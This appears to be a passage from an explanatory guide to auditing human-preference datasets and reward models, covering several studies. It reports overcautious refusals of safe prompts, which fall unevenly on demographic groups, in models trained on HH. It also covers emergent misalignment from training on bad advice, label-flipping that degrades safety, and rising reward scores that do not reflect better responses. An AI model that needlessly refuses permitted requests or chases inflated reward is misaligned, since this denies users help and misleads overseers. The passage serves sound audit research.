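Asking the model to reason step by step helped only when combined with the refined instructions. Taking the most frequent score from ten runs made little difference overall. The largest gain was on one theme, where kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.49, but raw agreement rose only from 93% to 97%, a difference of about two interviews in 60. The comparisons are descriptive and cover one model from 2025, so the order of the results is more useful than their exact size.

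The refined prompt reached a kappa of 0.74 on the five interviews that Tang and colleagues used to test it during development, but only 0.49 on the 60 new ones. An auditor should therefore refine the prompt on one set of hand-coded pairs and estimate the model's errors on another, because using the same set for both will underestimate the errors and make the correction too small.

A model can also make the same mistake on every run. In the study of teachers' messages, four models coded the messages twice and reproduced their own codes with a kappa of 0.87 or more, even though their codes had low overlap with people's. Repeated runs are more useful for finding doubtful cases than for checking accuracy. If a model marks a response as harmful in six runs out of ten, a person should probably read it.

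### Finding features without a codebook

A model given a codebook applies only the codes that people have written. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, instead presents a three-step method that starts from the preference pairs.

An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild the difference from a few features. The autoencoder learns 32 features for the whole dataset, and about four are active in a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of it. At this stage the method uses neither the prompt nor the annotator's label.

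A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in a few words, such as "uses emojis". Another model uses that description to code 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these codes correlate significantly with the feature's values.

**Regression.** For each feature, the researchers estimate how well it predicts the label, allowing for length:

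P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature value + γ × difference in word count)

Here σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and β measures how strongly the feature is associated with being preferred. Movva and colleagues also convert the result into a change in the response's chance of winning. On LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request is associated with a 31 percentage point lower chance of winning, and the rejected refusals are often correct. In HH, complying with a violent or illegal request is associated with a 14 point lower chance. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that the features caused the choices.

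A comparison with a reward model trained on the same labels shows how much the features capture. Across five datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.587 on HH and the reward model scored 0.789. The features therefore miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH.

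Movva and colleagues also checked the features against 5,000 rationales from Community Alignment, a dataset whose annotators sometimes explained their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of the rationales mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Matching ignored direction, so a rationale that praised the discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The result therefore shows that features and rationales often concern the same subject, but not that the features match the annotators' reasons.

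### What a reader sees that the features miss

In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found an explanation that an auditor couldn't get from the number alone. The annotators seem to have disliked advice that the user hadn't asked for, rather than sustainability itself. For example, when a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the rejected response recommended renting clothes or shopping second-hand. Another annotator in the same dataset praised a restaurant recommendation for its local and sustainable ingredients. The strongest feature in that case was "uses culturally specific or international framing", which doesn't capture the annotator's reason.

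A reader can also notice annotators' mistakes. Another annotator preferred a response because it made clear that the design program Sketch is for iOS, but the response said macOS. The strongest feature in that example concerned an impersonal, analytical style, and a feature of style can't show that the annotator misread the text. The method is also poorly suited to judging correctness in general, since it doesn't use the prompt and Movva and colleagues tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers.

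Subtracting one response from the other also hides any fault that both share. In one HH conversation, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The preferred response asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose instead, and the rejected one suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing. Chehbouni and colleagues could see that both responses are harmful, but the features describe only how the two differ, so the method could not have produced the finding that 43.7% of preferred responses are harmful.

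Features with similar descriptions can also suggest opposite preferences. In HH, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raises a response's chance of winning by seven points, but a feature described as asking for clarification instead of giving information raises it by three. One possible reason is that HH mixes two tasks. Asking a question delays help for someone with a wilting plant, but it may be a safe reply to someone who wants to steal a car. Running the regression separately on the helpful and harmless parts would test this explanation.

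The features are still useful for choosing what to read. They cover every pair and can reveal patterns that few readers would think to count, such as HH annotators' tendency to prefer responses that don't mention robots or aliens. Movva and colleagues recommend looking at pairs with a range of values for a feature, including weak ones. After reading 20 such pairs for sustainability, an auditor might replace the feature with the code *gives advice on a subject the user did not raise*. Coders could then apply it to a random sample that includes users who did ask about sustainability, and see whether responses on the subject still lose.

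## Testing whether a finding affects the trained model

Even if annotators reject unrequested advice about sustainability, the trained model may discuss the subject as readily as before. Other pairs may favor such advice, or preference training may barely change the language model's existing behavior. Some flaws also cancel out because both responses in a pair share them. For example, if both flatter the user equally, a reward model can't learn from that pair whether to favor flattery.

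A rare flaw can matter a great deal when few other pairs cover the same subject. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pairs concern dangerous chemicals, and annotators preferred the response with instructions in 40 of them. The flaw affects only 0.4% of the dataset but 80% of the pairs about dangerous chemicals.

### Changing the data and retraining

To find out whether a flaw matters, the auditor changes the affected pairs, retrains the model and measures the behaviour they predicted from the audit. In the earlier example, 50 of the 300 coded pairs had exactly one response that asked a clarifying question, and annotators rejected that response in 38 of the 50. At the same rates, a dataset of 10,000 pairs would have about 1,267 pairs in which annotators rejected the response with the question and 400 in which they preferred it. The auditor therefore predicts that a model trained on this dataset will ask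 too few questions.

Removing 867 of the 1,267 rejections would leave 400 pairs on each side. Removing all of them would be a poor test, because the remaining 400 pairs would all favour the question and teach the opposite bias. Reversing the labels on about 434 of the rejections would also balance the pairs without shrinking the dataset, but would add labels that no annotator gave. A third option is to add new pairs: *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in preference models to their training data and reduces them with counterfactual examples, which target one biased feature at a time.

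The auditor also needs a control version of the dataset, with 867 random pairs removed. Invented results from three training runs per version might look like this:

| Training data | Asks a question when the prompt is unclear | Asks a question when the prompt is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12–14% | 2–3% |
| 867 coded pairs removed | 21–25% | 3–4% |
| 867 random pairs removed | 11–14% | 2–3% |

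The control shows that the loss of 867 pairs doesn't explain the change, and the repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance. The last column would show whether the model had started asking questions indiscriminately. Choosing the test prompts before training makes sense because two trained models differ in many ways, and one of those differences may fit the prediction by chance.

### What random controls have shown

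In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested two small reward models using about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They used features found inside a reward model to rank the pairs by how strongly the two responses differed on safety, then reversed the labels on the top 0.5%, roughly 510 pairs. Accuracy on a safety test fell from 92.3% to 83.1% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 86.9% in the larger one. As a control, they reversed the same number of randomly chosen labels, which changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

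Repairing the data had a much smaller effect. When Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of pairs that scored worst on safety, the smaller model's accuracy was 1.2 points higher than after random removal, and the larger model's was 2.1 points higher. Random removals of different sizes changed the smaller model's accuracy by up to 1.8 points, so its 1.2-point gain could be due to chance. Both models also started above 92% accuracy, which left little room for improvement.

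The examples that look worst to a coder may not be the ones that affect the model most. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions too, a side effect called emergent misalignment. These were single answers for the model to imitate, not preference pairs, but the design suits an audit well. Paulo and colleagues trained each version of the dataset 12 times:

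| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | No significant change |
| The 20% with the most estimated influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least estimated influence | Almost 55% |

They estimated influence by comparing the change each training example would make to the model's weights with the change the misaligned answers would make. The most influential examples differed between models, so the result of a removal test on one model may not hold for another.

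Paulo and colleagues also found that a random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced at least as much misalignment as the full set. So an auditor who removes most of the flawed pairs and sees no change can't conclude that those pairs were harmless, because the remaining ones may be enough to cause the behaviour.

### The training runs in the HH audit

Chehbouni and colleagues tested their findings on three base models from 2019 to 2023: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose older models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute any safety behaviour to HH. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses and then applied DPO.

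They trained three versions of each model, one on only the helpful part of the data, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset without the 6,724 pairs (4.2%) whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on 250 safe prompts designed to catch unnecessary refusals and 200 unsafe ones. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

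| Model | Prompts | Helpful only | Full | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Training on the full dataset made every model refuse many more unsafe prompts, but also many more safe ones. It made the models less toxic too. When GPT-2 was given the openings of toxic texts to continue, the version trained on the helpful part produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 54% of the openings, compared with 16% for the version trained on the full dataset. So the harmful responses among the preferred ones didn't stop HH from reducing toxicity, but they may have limited the reduction. Chehbouni and colleagues could have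 tested this by training on a version of the dataset without those responses.

The preferred responses that the coders called unhelpful seem to have had a more visible effect. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on only the helpful part. Pythia's response to a question about how to terminate a contract was an apology, a statement that it didn't understand and a request to rephrase it. The program would count this as a refusal, so part of the apparent gain in safety comes from responses like this one.

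Refusals also differed by demographic group. Chehbouni and colleagues put each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part of HH, while "young" and "old" are more common in the helpful part. The models may have learned to associate some groups with harmful requests.

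The filtered version was meant to test this explanation. Models trained on it refused fewer safe prompts for nearly every identity term. But GPT-2's refusals fell by 12 points on the general unsafe prompts and by 11 on the safe ones, so it may have become less likely to refuse prompts of any kind.

A control with 6,724 random pairs removed would have helped, provided it removed as many pairs from each part of the dataset as the filter did. The harmless part has about 42,500 training pairs. If all the filtered pairs came from there, it lost 16% of its examples, whereas random removal from the whole dataset would take only about 1,800 pairs from it.

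These refusal rates are now mainly of historical interest. Current assistants start from far more capable models, which interpret questions more accurately and are less likely to refuse one because of a single word. Their developers also combine many datasets with separate safety training, so HH would be a small part of the mixture. An auditor can still use a current model to test the prediction that groups mentioned mostly in red-teaming prompts will meet more unnecessary refusals.

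### Swapping labels in HH

Wu tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 HH training pairs. The experiment used two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with two billion. Wu trained three or five copies at each swap rate and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

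The reward margin is the average amount by which the preferred response outscores the rejected one. According to a fitted curve, DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6% were. DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It fell to chance level only when 50% were swapped.

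The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures separate. Suppose 90% of annotators would prefer response A to response B. If someone swaps 20% of such labels at random, the share favouring A becomes:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The score gap that fits these labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair does not change.

A smaller margin is not a problem in itself. If every gap shrank by half, the developer could double the scores and have the original reward model back. But the order of the responses changed too. At 10% swaps, DeBERTa's choice differed from the clean model's on 11.3% of test pairs. For accuracy to fall by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. (Some choices would also change if the model were retrained on clean labels from a different random start.)

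Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the clean reward model. At 50% swaps, choosing from more responses brought no improvement, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising. This is expected because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of four even if the scores are meaningless. A developer therefore can't take rising reward scores as evidence of better responses.

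### Close calls and clear ones

In another version of the experiment, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap based on reward margin. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping those on the pairs with the largest margins left it mostly intact. DeBERTa's choices differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin swaps and 23% after the large-margin swaps.

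Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close calls. During training, the adjustment for each pair is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives to the label. That factor is 0.5 for a pair with no score gap and about 0.05 for a pair the model already ranks correctly by three points. Once the model has learned the obvious distinctions, it learns mostly from close pairs, so reversing their labels teaches it the wrong fine distinctions.

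But the same formula gives a reason to expect the opposite result. Reversing the label on the pair with the three-point gap raises the adjustment to about 0.95, a large adjustment in the wrong direction. Clear pairs may resemble so many correctly labelled ones that these outweigh the reversed labels, but the experiment doesn't test this. The experiment's result is a good reason to check close pairs carefully, though it needs replication with other datasets and other measures of closeness.

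Real labelling errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a reversed label as depending on the pair's content and how its responses relate to each other. Swapping labels at random may therefore underestimate the damage from real errors if annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

The human choice-blindness experiment doesn't measure how common such errors are. Wu set the swap rate at 20%, and the 91% of swaps that went unreported show only that people often miss a change made after they choose. An ordinary annotation platform records the original choice, so someone who would miss a later swap may still have given the right label.

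The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers is slightly more informative. If every pair had one right answer and both groups made independent errors at the same rate, that rate would be about 25%, since 0.75² + 0.25² is roughly 0.63. The 25% is an estimate that depends on those assumptions, not a measured error rate, and Wu puts the existing noise lower, at 10–15%. If 25% of labels were already wrong, swapping 16.3% of all labels at random would raise the total only to about 33%, because some swaps would correct existing mistakes.

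### Relabelling refusals in Arena

Movva and colleagues changed labels to repair a dataset. They had found that LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, even correct ones, so they took up to 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and relabeled the refusal as the preferred response. They then retrained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B and tested it on RewardBench 2.

Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, so the repaired model still failed more than half of them. The "37%" gain in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. Results on the other subjects, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

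Movva and colleagues do not compare this result with the effect of 1,000 random reversals in their main text, but random errors are a poor explanation for it. Guessing would score 25%, and the original model scored much lower because it had learned to prefer the unsafe response. Random errors could have moved its score towards 25%, but would be very unlikely to raise it to 46%.

Reversing the labels on all pairs that share a feature can also reverse some that were right. For example, an annotator may have rightly voted against a needless refusal of a harmless question, and rewarding that refusal could teach the model to refuse too much. Before reversing 1,000 labels, an auditor could read a random 100 of the pairs and count the needless refusals. After retraining, the auditor could test whether the new model refuses more safe prompts that look dangerous than the original did.

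The same labels affect how people compare finished models, because LMArena ranks chatbots by users' votes. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the rankings with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The new ranking makes sense for choosing a safe assistant, but it no longer describes what the site's users preferred.

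### Examining a reward model without retraining

Retraining is expensive, and an outside auditor may have access only to a finished reward model. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, propose a cheaper measure called feature imprint, which estimates how much a coded feature adds to a response's score:

score = baseline for the pair + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the conversation has it and 0 otherwise, and its β is the imprint. Each pair has its own baseline, so the estimate comes from differences between the two conversations in a pair, which share a prompt.

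Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo code both conversations in each of the 160,800 HH pairs for 19 features. They compared two public reward models from OpenAssistant, one trained on three other datasets and the other on those three plus HH. With HH added, the imprint of harmlessness, meaning the difference in reward score associated with it, rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 2.09 gives the harmless conversation an 89% chance of being preferred when the other features are equal.

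The later model's scores still contradicted the human label on 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on them. When both reward models' scores contradicted a human label, GPT-4 Turbo tended to disagree with the label too. These labels may be mistaken, or the two responses may be nearly equal.

Feature imprint is a correlation, so a feature that the codebook leaves out could account for part of it. It also depends on the coding, and some codes changed when a different model assigned them. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in either helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs, so the estimate for harmlessness comes from a minority of the dataset.

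Rewriting the responses gives more direct evidence of what affects a score. Revel and colleagues had a language model change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Agreement between the scores and the human labels fell by three points, to 71%. When the preferred conversation became less positive in tone, the odds of a new disagreement rose by about 13%.

An auditor could use the same approach to find out whether a reward model favours sympathy. The auditor would add "Sorry to hear that!" to 200 responses and an equally long neutral sentence to copies of the same responses, then compare the scores. If the sympathetic versions consistently score higher, the reward model favours the phrase for reasons beyond its length. The auditor would still have to test the chatbot itself to learn whether it has become more sympathetic, because its developer may have used other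 rewards or stopped training before the preference had much effect.
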